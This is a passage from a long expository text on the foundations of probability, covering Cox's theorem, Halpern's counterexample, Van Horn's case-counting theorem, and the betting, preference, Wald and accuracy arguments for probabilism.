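where m can be any positive number. In other words, w(A|C)^m + w(not-A|C)^m = 1.

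The number m looks like a further choice that the robot's designer has to make, but it makes no difference to the reasoning. Suppose m is 2. A proposition with plausibility 0.6 then has a denial with plausibility 0.8, which looks odd until we square both numbers and get 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. Squaring does not disturb the multiplication rule either, since the square of a product is the product of the squares. So whatever m is, we can define P as w^m and obtain

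P(AB|C) = P(B|C) P(A|BC)

P(A|C) + P(not-A|C) = 1

These are the product rule and the sum rule, and P is what Jaynes called probability. Van Horn removes m at an earlier stage. He finds the value that a proposition and its denial share when they are equally plausible, then raises every plausibility to the power that turns this value into one half. When m is 2, the value is about 0.707, and its square is one half.

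### The general rule for "A or B"

The robot needs no further assumption for "or", since "A or B" means that A and B are not both false. Starting from there and using the two rules in turn, we get

P(A or B|C) = 1 − P(not-A and not-B|C)

= 1 − P(not-A|C) P(not-B|not-A, C)

= 1 − P(not-A|C) [1 − P(B|not-A, C)]

= P(A|C) + P(not-A and B|C)

The last term is the probability that B is true without A, which equals P(B|C) [1 − P(A|BC)], or P(B|C) − P(AB|C). The general sum rule is therefore

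P(A or B|C) = P(A|C) + P(B|C) − P(AB|C)

The subtraction corrects for counting the overlap twice. In the bag of ten balls, "even" has probability 0.5 and "higher than 6" has probability 0.4. Balls 8 and 10 fit both descriptions, so the overlap has probability 0.2, and "even or higher than 6" has probability 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7. This agrees with the direct count, which leaves out only balls 1, 3 and 5.

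If A and B cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. The same holds for any finite number of propositions that exclude one another. Textbooks usually begin with this addition rule as an axiom. Jaynes thought that made it look arbitrary, and he wanted to show that it follows from consistency. Because no probability exceeds 1, the general rule also requires P(AB|C) to be at least P(A|C) + P(B|C) − 1. A robot that gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.5 must give AB at least 0.3, and at most 0.5 because AB cannot be more probable than B.

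The derivation depends at every step on the ordinary logic of "and" and "not", and a different logic can lead to different rules. In quantum mechanics, some measurements cannot be made together, and no single system of ordinary logic covers all their results. Holik, Plastino and Sáenz extended Cox's method to this setting and obtained the probabilities of quantum theory. Their later paper, *Natural information measures in Cox' approach for contextual probabilistic theories* (2018), builds on that work.

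### Scale, starting values and consistency

The robot could store the square roots or logarithms of probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, as long as it converted the rules to match. Podobnik and Živko (2005) write out both versions in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*. On the logarithmic scale, certainty is 0, all other plausibilities are negative, and the robot adds where it would otherwise multiply. The rule for denials becomes clumsier, because e raised to the plausibility of A plus e raised to the plausibility of not-A must equal 1. Cox compared the choice to measuring the steepness of a staircase as either an angle or the ratio of a step's height to its depth, which doesn't change how steep the stairs are. Jaynes compared it to temperature, where physicists prefer the Kelvin scale because the laws of thermodynamics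 are simplest on it, not because other scales are wrong. So when Jaynes said that consistency leads to a unique set of rules, he meant that any robot that meets the desiderata reasons as if it were using probabilities, even if its plausibilities are not numbers between 0 and 1.

The rules also do not determine the robot's starting probabilities. They relate probabilities to one another, but by themselves they fix only the values for certainty and impossibility. A robot that gives "even" a probability of 0.9 and "odd" a probability of 0.1 obeys them just as well as one that gives each 0.5. The probability of 0.1 for each ball in the bag was an extra assumption, which Jaynes justified with desideratum IIIc.

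Jaynes's argument shows that anyone who represents plausibilities by real numbers and uses rules with different content from his will either contradict themselves or violate another of the desiderata. He warned that it doesn't follow "that our rules have been proved consistent". Someone might still find two correct calculations that give the same proposition probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that no consistent mathematical system of sufficient strength can prove its own consistency, and Jaynes left open whether principles from outside probability theory could prove the rules consistent.

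Van Horn points out that probabilities calculated from weights on the possible cases, as in Carnap's system, meet all the requirements, so the requirements cannot contradict one another unless the arithmetic of weights is itself inconsistent. For problems with finitely many cases, this is as much reassurance as anyone could reasonably ask for. Jaynes's claim that all other rules fail is easier to attack, because it depends on every premise of the derivation, including some that Cox left unstated.

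## Which premises of Cox's theorem can be refused

People who rely on Cox's theorem tend to pass quickly over its premises. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), for example, presents probability as the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths and leaves the assumptions to a footnote. There are three: degrees of belief are real numbers, the system agrees with classical logic where nothing is uncertain, and different routes to a conclusion give the same result. These are too weak to prove the theorem. Van Horn gave a fuller list in his 2003 guide and summarised it in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*:

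- Plausibilities are real numbers.
- Logically equivalent propositions are equally plausible, and nothing is more plausible than a logical truth.
- The plausibility of A determines the plausibility of not-A, through a function S that never rises as its input rises.
- The plausibility of AB depends only on B|C and A|BC, through a continuous function F. If neither input represents impossibility, F rises strictly whenever one of them rises.
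- The robot has so many propositions that their plausibilities come as close as we like to any three values we choose (the density premise).

Every premise on this list has critics. Defenders of imprecise probability deny that a single real number should represent each degree of belief. A critic who accepts real numbers can still avoid Cox's conclusion by rejecting another premise.

### A robot with three grades of belief

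In 1990 Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who work on alternatives to probability, described a way of combining plausibilities that satisfies Cox's two basic assumptions about "and" and "not". In their scheme, the plausibility of "A and B" is the smaller of the two inputs, so F(x, y) = min(x, y), and the plausibility of "not A" is S(x) = 1 − x, where x is the plausibility of A.

A very simple robot can reason like this, giving plausibility 1 to whatever its information proves, 0 to whatever its information refutes, and 1/2 to everything else. Before the roll of a die, "even" has plausibility 1/2. If the robot supposes that the number is even, "six" also has plausibility 1/2. The robot gives "even and six" plausibility 1/2, which is the minimum of those two values. The minimum of three plausibilities is also the same however we group them. The robot therefore meets all three assumptions in the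 footnote.

The robot's plausibilities cannot be rescaled into probabilities. If rescaling replaced 1/2 with a probability p, then p × p would have to equal p in the die example. So p would be 0 or 1, and the robot would be certain about everything.

This robot violates the requirement that F be strictly increasing, because raising one input of min(1/2, 1/2) to 1 leaves the minimum at 1/2. It also violates Cox's assumption that F has continuous second derivatives, since the minimum has a kink where its inputs are equal. Aczél used a different premise, which the robot also violates, that the plausibilities of two mutually exclusive propositions determine the plausibility of "one or the other". The robot gives 1/2 to each of "one", "two", "even" and "odd", but it gives 1/2 to "one or two" and 1 to "even or odd".

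Strict increase is a modest requirement. The three-grade robot doesn't contradict itself, but it can't rank "even" as more plausible than "six", although every six is even and some even numbers are not sixes. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to require strict increase.

*The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) drops the premise that F strictly increases and requires only that it never decrease, so F could still be either the minimum or multiplication. The paper identifies the minimum with possibility theory, in which "A or B" is as plausible as the more plausible of the two. But it also keeps the rule that A's plausibility determines that of not-A. Under both rules, nothing could be in doubt, because "A or not-A" is certain and so either A or not-A would always have to be certain. Possibility theory avoids this by giving up the second rule, so A and not-A can both be fully possible.

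### Halpern's twelve cases

Halpern, in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), constructed a robot that is much harder to dismiss. Its F is smooth and strictly increasing, its S is 1 − x, and it adds the plausibilities of mutually exclusive propositions, yet its plausibilities cannot be rescaled into probabilities.

We can picture the example as a lottery with twelve tickets in four groups of three. Each ticket has a weight, and the plausibility that the winner is in some set is normally that set's share of the weight still in play. Halpern scaled the groups by very different powers of ten, but only the ratios within each group matter here:

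| Weights in the group | First ticket, given first or second | First or second, given the group | First ticket, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, applying F to the two middle columns gives the last one. In the top three rows, F is ordinary multiplication. In the bottom row, multiplication would give 3/19, but the robot shifts a tiny weight δ from the first ticket to the second whenever all three tickets in that group are still possible.

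F is not associative, because the result of combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 depends on which pair we combine first. Combining 5/11 and 11/19 first gives 5/19, and F(3/5, 5/19) is (3 − δ)/19. Combining 3/5 and 5/11 first gives 3/11, and F(3/11, 11/19) is 3/19. Multiplication remains associative under any change of scale, so no change of scale can turn this F into multiplication.

The robot still never gives one proposition two plausibilities. It could do so only if the twelve tickets contained a chain of propositions, each implying the next, with successive plausibilities of 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, and they don't. The two calculations come from different groups of tickets, and the robot never has to compare them.

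In Halpern's example, ruling out the third ticket in the last group slightly changes the relative plausibility of the first two. This is a little odd, because the news seems to have no bearing on which of them will win. But Cox's premises restrict only how propositions rank in plausibility, not the ratios between their plausibilities, and Halpern made δ too small to reverse any comparison.

### The density premise

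Cox's proof, like Jaynes's, derives associativity by working out the plausibility of ABC in two ways. This shows that F is associative for any three values that some A, B and C actually have. The rest of the proof assumes that F is associative for all values, which does not follow and is false for Halpern's robot.

The logician Jeff Paris closed the gap in 1994 by stating the density premise explicitly. For any three numbers between 0 and 1 and any margin of error, however small, the robot must have a chain of propositions whose successive plausibilities fall within that margin of the three numbers. Since F is continuous, its associativity on the plausibilities that occur then extends to all values between 0 and 1. Paris did not find the premise appealing, and remarked that once someone fills in the details of Cox's proof, "some of the attractiveness of the original is lost".

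A finite set of propositions has only finitely many plausibilities, so they can't come close to every number. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, point out that Paris's version of the theorem therefore does not cover a roll of two dice. Grillo (2026), in *The universal logic of repeated experiments*, raises the same objection for a single coin toss.

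Jaynes's proof needs something like density, which no single problem of the kind he approved of can supply. He insisted that every problem start from a finite set of propositions, and he allowed infinite sets only as well-behaved limits of finite ones. Terenin and Draper call the proof incorrect as written, and Halpern's example confirms this.

### What the repairs cost

Halpern had claimed that nobody who proved a version of the theorem, Cox included, had seen the need to make associativity hold for all values. Paul Snow, replying in 1998 to an earlier version of the paper, pointed out that Cox had seen the need and had explicitly assumed the general equation in 1946. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern conceded the point but thought it made Cox's argument worse. Any associative F with continuous second derivatives becomes multiplication after a change of scale, whether or not it has anything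 to do with belief, so assuming associativity outright means assuming most of the product rule.

The sum rule has the same problem, because Cox's equation for S also follows only for values that occur, and he assumed it for the rest. Halpern found that almost nobody except Paris had mentioned this. With both assumptions the theorem applies to finite problems, but those assumptions govern how F and S behave on numbers that are not the plausibility of anything. A designer who cares only about the robot's actual beliefs has little reason to accept them.

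Another repair is to let the robot also consider endless tosses of a fair coin, unrelated to the lottery. From sequences of tosses it can build chains with plausibilities as close as we like to 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. Its two routes would then lead to different plausibilities for the same proposition, so Halpern's F would fail the consistency test. But this repair requires the robot to hold opinions about coin tosses even when its problem doesn't involve them, and those opinions must satisfy all the other premises.

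Halpern thought the most reasonable repair was to require the same F and S in every problem. Each problem can then be finite, as long as the problems together supply all the chains that density requires. This fits Jaynes's project well, because his robot is a single machine whose designer has to choose how it combines plausibilities before knowing which problems it will face. A robot with Halpern's F would reason consistently about the twelve-ticket lottery but contradict itself in some other problem. Van Horn defends the theorem in a similar way. He argues that logic has one relation of entailment for all subjects, so plausible reasoning should have one plausibility function, and whatever distinguishes two problems belongs in the information to the right of the bar.

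So the conflict with finite sets weakens Jaynes's proof more than his position. But he is still committed to a requirement he never listed among the desiderata, that the robot must be ready to make ever finer distinctions of plausibility. None of the repairs Halpern considered allows a reasoner with only, say, twenty degrees of belief.

Terenin and Draper replace density with an axiom about repetition. If the robot can reason about one roll of a die, it must be able to reason about two unrelated rolls, using the same F to combine a result from one with a result from the other. Three runs of Halpern's lottery are then enough to rule out his robot. The robot can take a proposition with plausibility 3/5 from one run, 5/11 from another and 11/19 from the third. Because the runs are unrelated, these propositions form the missing chain. Terenin and Draper were struck that repeated events, the core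 of the frequentist view, could replace the density assumption in a theory of belief. The axiom is natural for dice, but less so for the question of whether a particular man is a thief, because the robot has to imagine repetitions of a night that happened once.

Their proof also has a weak point. They derive the strict increase of F from a continuity axiom, under which a proposition's plausibility rises to that of the limit as the proposition comes to cover more cases. If "rises" allows the plausibility to stay level for a while, the derivation fails, because the three-grade robot then satisfies all five of their axioms for a die. Their theorem therefore needs "rises" to mean "strictly increases", which brings back the premise that excluded Dubois and Prade's rule.

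Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, do not assume continuity or density. Their robot gives a plausible value to any unknown quantity, such as Beethoven's weight on his fifth birthday. A proposition A becomes the quantity I_A, which is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false, and the plausibility of A is the plausible value of I_A. They make two main assumptions. The first is that multiplying a quantity by a fixed number multiplies its plausible value by the same number, as in a change of units. The second is that the plausible value of X × I_A given C depends on X only through the plausible value of X given A and C.

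The product rule then takes one step. Let v be the plausible value of X given A and C. The constant v has the same plausible value, so we can put it in place of X without changing the answer. The plausible value of v × I_A is v times the plausibility of A. If X is I_B, this gives

P(AB|C) = P(B|AC) × P(A|C)

The quantity for not-A is 1 − I_A, so the sum rule follows if plausible values also respect changes of zero point, as when 20 degrees Celsius becomes 68 Fahrenheit. Halpern's F breaks the rule about changes of units, so that rule excludes his robot.

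The proof is very short, and its assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion. Probability theory calls quantities that behave this way expected values. In everyday use, a plausible value might instead mean the most likely value, which violates the second assumption. Suppose A has probability 0.6. If X is almost sure to be 5 when A is true, the most likely value of X × I_A is 5. If 5 is only narrowly the most likely value of X when A is true, the most likely value of X × I_A is 0, because A has a 0.4 probability of being false. Someone who isn't already inclined to reason with expected values has little reason to start from these assumptions.

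### Van Horn's theorem: counting cases

Van Horn's 2017 theorem needs only four properties, taken from propositional logic: equivalent statements are interchangeable (R1), defining new shorthand doesn't change plausibilities (R2), adding irrelevant information doesn't change them either (R3), and A is less plausible than B if, given the information, A implies B but B doesn't imply A (R4). The theorem doesn't assume that plausibilities are numbers, or even that any two of them can be compared, and it has no premises about F, S or density.

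The proof has three stages. Suppose the robot's information X leaves n cases open, and A is true in m of them. A case here is a truth assignment, a complete list of which basic propositions are true and which are false. By R2 the robot can introduce a new symbol for each case, and by R1 it can restate the question in those symbols and drop the old ones. All that remains is "one of these m cases, out of n", so A|X can depend only on m and n. Next, the robot can add irrelevant information that splits every case into k cases, for instance that one of k other possibilities holds. This turns m and n into km and kn, and by R3 the plausibility stays the same, so only the ratio m/n matters. Finally, R4 makes a larger ratio strictly more plausible than a smaller one. Plausibilities therefore correspond exactly to the fractions from 0 to 1, with

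P(A|X) = (cases in which A and X are true) / (cases in which X is true)

The product and sum rules follow by counting. Van Horn proves the old definition of probability as favourable cases over possible cases instead of assuming it. R4 also excludes the three-grade robot, since "six" implies "even" but not the reverse.

The result goes further than Cox's, because it supplies the probabilities as well as the rules that connect them. These probabilities can still be unequal, as in Van Horn's example, a puzzle by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Of three boxes with two drawers each, one has gold coins in both drawers, one has silver in both, and one has gold in one drawer and silver in the other. You open the first drawer of the second box and find gold. A full list of the possibilities must say what is in all three boxes, not just whether the second is the all-gold box or the mixed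 one. Six arrangements fit what you found, and in four of them the other drawer holds gold, so the probability of gold there is 2/3.

Carnap rejected this weighting, saying that adopting it amounted to a resolution "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". Under it, the probability of another sunrise after 10,000 is still 1/2. The same happens with three ravens if no premise connects their colours. Each raven is black or not, so there are eight cases. Learning that the first two are black leaves two cases, and the third is black in one of them, so its probability is still 1/2.

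Van Horn, following Jaynes, replies that Carnap left information out of the premise. People who learn from ravens already believe something that connects one raven with another, and the robot must be given that belief too. For example, suppose someone draws a ball three times from an urn with two balls, putting it back each time. The premise is that the urn holds zero, one or two white balls, and that each draw picks one of the two balls. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 cases, and the third draw is white in 12 of them, so the probability of white is 1/2. If the first two draws are white, ten cases remain, eight with two white balls and two with one. The third draw is white in nine of the ten, so the robot has learned from experience by counting equally weighted cases.

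This answers the objection that the theorem forbids learning, but the difficulty is now in choosing the premise. Suppose the premise describes each ball as white or not white instead of giving the number of white balls. The urn can then be filled in four ways instead of three, which gives 32 cases. Twelve remain after two white draws, and the third draw is white in ten of them, so its probability of being white is 5/6 instead of 9/10. Both premises are reasonable ways to write down "an urn with two balls of unknown colour". The theorem fixes the probability once someone has written the premise, but it does not determine which premise expresses what a person knows.

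R3 is also stronger than it looks. It treats information that shares no symbols with the question as irrelevant, so unless the premise connects them, the colour of one raven is irrelevant to the colour of the next. Carnap's preferred measure violates R3 because it builds in a connection between individuals with the same property. Van Horn can defend R3 on the grounds that in deductive logic a statement about one raven yields no conclusion about another. Carnap could answer that an inductive logic shouldn't keep this feature of deduction, because inductive support is the kind that deduction can't provide. Van Horn also leaves open whether propositions can express everything a person knows, including a vague sense that some things tend to go together.

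*Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* responds to a reader who objected to the strength of R4. It argues that a reasoner has no basis for giving probability zero to a case that its information doesn't rule out. This is persuasive if the premise contains all the information, an assumption the rest of the theorem also depends on.

### Denials that don't behave

Both Cox and Van Horn extend classical logic, in which "A or not-A" is always true. The philosopher Mark Colyvan objects that this law of excluded middle is a substantive assumption, and that Cox's theorem can fail for someone who reasons by a different logic. The derivation uses the law when it equates "not-not-A" with A, so that S[S(x)] = x. Some logicians reject that step in mathematics, where they count a statement as true only if someone can prove it. Others doubt it in borderline cases, such as whether a man with thinning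 hair is bald.

Jaynes had restricted his robot to propositions that are definitely true or false. "This man is bald" doesn't qualify until someone specifies how few hairs count as bald. Colyvan's objection therefore doesn't undermine the theorem for such propositions, but it does mean the theorem can't show that probability is the only coherent way to handle every kind of uncertainty, because some uncertainty may concern whether a statement has a definite truth value at all.

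Glenn Shafer, who developed a theory of evidence based on belief functions, objects to the real-number premise and to both functional premises. His theory departs from the rule for denials because a degree of belief in it measures how much the evidence supports a proposition, and evidence that supports neither A nor not-A leaves both with belief 0. Suppose a witness who is reliable with probability 0.8 reports that a window was already broken. If the witness is unreliable, the report is not evidence either way. The report therefore gives belief 0.8 to "already broken" and 0 to its denial, which no evidence supports. Before the report, both beliefs were 0. Since a belief of 0 in the denial can go with a belief of either 0 or 0.8 in the proposition, no function S can determine the second belief from the first.

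The disagreement is about what the number is supposed to measure. Cox's assumption is hard to resist if the number measures how a reasoner's confidence divides between A and not-A, because settling one share settles the other. The assumption loses that appeal if the number measures how much evidence there is for A. Shafer similarly refuses to make the plausibility of "A and B" a function of two other plausibilities, since a body of evidence may support a combination in ways that no two numbers capture. Van Horn's theorem doesn't assume either function, so these objections don't apply to it directly. A defender of Shafer's theory would have to reject one of R1 to R4, or deny that the relevant evidence can be written as a premise.

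### From "can be" to "ought to be"

Terenin and Draper describe Cox's theorem as a representation theorem, which shows that certain systems of plausibilities can be rescaled into probabilities. Many people conclude from it that a rational person ought to reason with probabilities, but that stronger claim requires further argument.

A recent discussion of legal proof shows how easily the two run together. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo hold that courts decide cases by asking whether the prosecution's or the defence's explanation of the evidence is more plausible. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that this account is compatible with probability. Lazic lists requirements on plausibility judgements that closely follow Jaynes's desiderata. By Cox's theorem, he continues, one can map judgements that meet them onto probabilities. The plausibility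 of one explanation relative to the other then becomes the posterior odds:

P(prosecution's account | evidence) / P(defence's account | evidence)

He concludes that this calculation specifies how a judge or jury ought to compare explanations if their judgements are to remain coherent.

Lazic's list mentions neither density nor the functions F and S, and a trial with a handful of rival explanations is the kind of finite problem in which Halpern's counterexample matters. He could add the missing premises, for example by requiring the same method of combination for all trials, but the "ought" would then depend on them too. A juror who thinks that two explanations can't be ranked, or who sorts them only into "refuted", "open" and "proved", has not contradicted herself. The theorem gives no reason why jurors should want finer distinctions, so Lazic would need to supply one to criticise her.

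The change of scale also matters more in a courtroom than in the abstract theory. Suppose the prosecution's account has probability 0.8 and the defence's 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. A juror whose plausibilities are the square roots of these probabilities ranks the accounts in the same order and is just as consistent, but her ratio is 2 to 1. If the law required one account to be three times as plausible as the other, the two scales would give different verdicts. Lazic's relative plausibility therefore equals the posterior odds only after someone has chosen the probability scale, and whoever sets a legal threshold has to state which scale it uses.

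Most real jurors will not meet the conditions. If a juror's judgements give different results by different routes, the theorem implies that no probabilities can represent them, but it doesn't determine which judgements she should change or show what she would lose by keeping them all. Persuading her, or anyone else who doubts a premise, requires a different kind of reason, such as a harm that comes from breaking the rules.

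## Arguments from betting, preference and accuracy

Several other arguments for the rules of probability try to identify such a harm. They claim that people who break the rules accept bets that must lose money, make inconsistent choices, or hold beliefs that are further from the truth than they need to be.

### Sure losses

Ramsey mentioned the betting argument in passing in 1926, and de Finetti built his theory on it in 1937. Suppose a woman has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She has spent $1.30 on two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1, so she loses 30 cents whether or not it rains. If her credences added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could guarantee her a loss by buying the two tickets from her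 instead. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

The argument has three premises:

1. A person with credence q in a proposition should be willing to buy or sell, for q dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true.
2. If her credences break the rules of probability, some set of tickets at those prices is certain to lose her money.
3. It is irrational to be willing to accept such a set.

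It follows that rational credences obey the rules. The second premise is a theorem, and the rain tickets illustrate it for the sum rule. For the product rule, de Finetti used bets with a refund. Let q be her price for a ticket that pays $1 if A and E are both true and returns the price if E is false. She could get exactly the same payments by buying a $1 ticket on AE and a second ticket that pays q if E is false. If the two methods cost different amounts, a bookmaker can sell her the dearer one and buy the cheaper one from her. To be safe she needs

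q = P(AE) + q × P(not-E)

and therefore q × P(E) = P(AE). This is the product rule, with q as P(A|E).

John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. If a person's prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Each ticket's expected value, by her own probabilities, equals its price, so any set of tickets has an expected gain of zero, whereas a set that lost money in every case would have a negative one. Without this result the argument would have little force, because people who obeyed the rules might be just as vulnerable to a guaranteed loss.

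### From a loss to a fault in belief

Nobody has to bet, and few people ever meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. The woman's credences also make a sure gain possible, since she would make 30 cents if someone bought both tickets from her. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book. He replies that people should accept bets they think favourable as well as bets they think fair. Coherent people can then make sure gains too, for example by buying both tickets at 40 cents each, but only incoherent people will accept a sure loss.

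In 1979, Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara raised a harder objection, that losing money has nothing to do with whether a belief is true. Most defenders now answer that the loss is only a symptom of giving two values to the same thing, a fault that is there even if the person never bets. Together, the two rain tickets are worth exactly $1, yet the woman values them at $1.30 when someone offers them separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* quotes Ramsey's remark that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered".

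This answer assumes that the value of two bets is the sum of their separate values. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both. Defenders can measure the payments by their value to the person instead of in dollars, but then they need a theory of value as well as a theory of belief.

Brian Hedden found a subtler gap, in the premise about prices. Suppose the woman uses both of her credences to judge the 70-cent rain ticket. She would gain 30 cents if it rains and lose 70 cents if it doesn't. Multiplying each amount by her credence in that outcome gives a gain of 0.7 × 30 = 21 cents and a loss of 0.6 × 70 = 42 cents, so she should refuse. She would break even at about 54 cents for the rain ticket and 46 cents for the other. Those prices add up to a dollar, so no bookmaker can exploit them. The price of 70 cents is right only for someone whose credence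 in no rain is 0.3, so the premise already assumes part of the sum rule.

A defender could answer that she now acts on 0.54 and 0.46, so these are her real credences. This answer works if a credence is by definition whatever guides a person's choices, as Ramsey more or less thought. But if confidence is a state of mind that can exist without any tendency to act on it, the betting argument shows only that a person who breaks the rules combines beliefs with values badly.

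### Savage's axioms on choice

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, avoided prices altogether. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he started from a person's preferences among acts, where an act has some consequence in each possible state of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, means getting wet if it rains and having free hands if it doesn't. Apart from some technical conditions, his axioms are:

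- The person can rank all acts, and the ranking is transitive: if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h.
- If two acts have the same consequences whenever E is false, her preference between them depends only on their consequences when E is true (the sure-thing principle).
- She ranks consequences in the same way in every state, and which of two events she would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
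- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the world into finitely many events so improbable that changing a consequence in any one of them would not reverse her preference.

Savage proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, calculated from exactly one probability distribution and a utility, a numerical measure of how much she values each consequence. The probabilities come from her choices, so if she would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, rain is more probable for her. The axiom about small events turns this ranking into numbers by letting her compare rain with combinations of ever finer events, such as long sequences of coin tosses. This axiom requires infinitely many states, so Savage needed an assumption much like the density premise in Cox's theorem.

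Critics have attacked nearly all of these axioms. Many people cannot rank every pair of acts, and $100 may be worth more to someone in a state where she has lost her job. The French economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known case against the sure-thing principle. It involves a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
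| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, but prefer D to C. A and B differ only on the first 11 tickets, where A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D. The sure-thing principle therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. Savage made the popular choices himself but changed his mind when he laid out the options this way. Other people look at the table and keep their original choices.

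People who make these choices may still give each ticket a probability of 1/100. They reject Savage's rule for choosing and so block his derivation, but their choices aren't evidence that probability is the wrong measure of belief. The choices Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 challenge that measure more directly, because no single set of probabilities fits them.

Choosing as if one had certain beliefs is also different from actually having them. Lyle Zynda (2000) showed that we can multiply all of a person's probabilities by 9 and add 1, giving a scale from 1 to 10, and adjust the rule for choosing to compensate. The new numbers fit the same choices, but a proposition and its denial now add up to 11. Expected utility is a simpler rule, which gives theorists a reason to describe people using probabilities, but it places no demand on the people themselves. Christensen similarly objects in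 *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001) that Savage's argument and the betting argument both connect beliefs to preferences, when it isn't clear that preferences have anything to do with whether a belief is a good one.

### Wald's theorem

Abraham Wald reached a similar result in the 1940s from a frequentist starting point. He compared rules for turning data into decisions by their risk, which is their average loss over repeated use in each possible state of the world. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

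Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient after a test that is positive for 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The loss is 10 for leaving an ill patient untreated and 1 for treating a healthy one. The rule "treat if positive" then has a risk, or expected loss, of 2 if the patient is ill and 0.1 if the patient is healthy. "Treat if negative" has higher risks in both states, 8 and 0.9, so it is inadmissible. "Always treat" has risks of 0 and 1, and "never treat" has risks of 10 and 0. Neither of these is worse than "treat if positive" in both states.

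Wald's complete class theorem states that, under mild conditions, every admissible rule in a problem with finitely many states minimises the average risk for some prior over those states. We can show why by plotting each rule as a point, with its risk for ill patients on one axis and for healthy patients on the other. The doctor can also choose between rules at random, which fills in the straight lines between the points and produces a region without dents. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of this region. A straight line that touches the region there without entering it corresponds to a pair of non-negative weights for the two risks, and no point in the region has a lower weighted total than the rule's. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, they form a prior. For example, "Treat if positive" minimises the average risk for any prior probability of illness between about 1.2%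 and 31%. Conversely, a rule is admissible if it minimises the average risk for a prior that gives every state a positive probability.

So a frequentist who avoids inadmissible rules will behave like a Bayesian with some prior. But the weights in that prior need not be anyone's beliefs. Doubling the loss assigned to leaving an ill patient untreated changes the choice of rule in the same way as doubling the prior odds of illness, so we can't tell from the doctor's decisions which of the two she had in mind.

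### Closeness to the truth

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, looked for an argument that concerned only truth. He treated a credence as an estimate of a proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Unlike a full belief, which is either right or wrong, an estimate can be judged by how close it is. One can sensibly estimate that a baseball player will get 3.27 hits in his next ten attempts, although that can't be exactly right.

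The usual measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and truth values. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If it rains, the woman's credences of 0.7 and 0.6 score 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, while credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.405. If it stays dry, her credences score 0.65 and the alternatives 0.605. She could have been more accurate whatever the weather, and she can work this out in advance.

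We can see why this happens by plotting her credence in rain on one axis and her credence in no rain on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs of credences form the straight line between them. The perpendicular from (0.7, 0.6) meets that line at (0.55, 0.45). By Pythagoras, moving there reduces the squared distance to each outcome by the square of the perpendicular's length, and that square is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. With more propositions the line becomes a many-sided solid, but the same reasoning applies.

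The argument needs two further premises to show that rational credences are coherent. The first is that the Brier score, or something sufficiently like it, is the right measure of inaccuracy. The second is that it is irrational to hold credences if some alternative is certain to be more accurate, provided that no other credences are certain to be more accurate than that alternative. Coherent credences always meet this proviso.

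### Which measure of error?

The result depends on squaring the distances. If we add them up without squaring, the woman's error is 0.9 if it rains and 1.1 if it doesn't, and the coherent alternative has exactly the same error. With three possibilities, incoherent beliefs can even have a smaller error than coherent ones. Someone who gives each of three horses a 1/3 chance of winning has a total error of 4/3 whichever horse wins. Someone who is certain that each of them will lose has a total error of 1.

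Joyce excluded plain distance by imposing six conditions on measures of inaccuracy. Most are mild, such as the condition that moving one credence closer to the truth, with the others unchanged, reduces inaccuracy. The one that excludes plain distance requires that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. Joyce's motto for it was "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that plain distance is a natural measure of error and that Joyce's conditions exclude it without a good enough reason.

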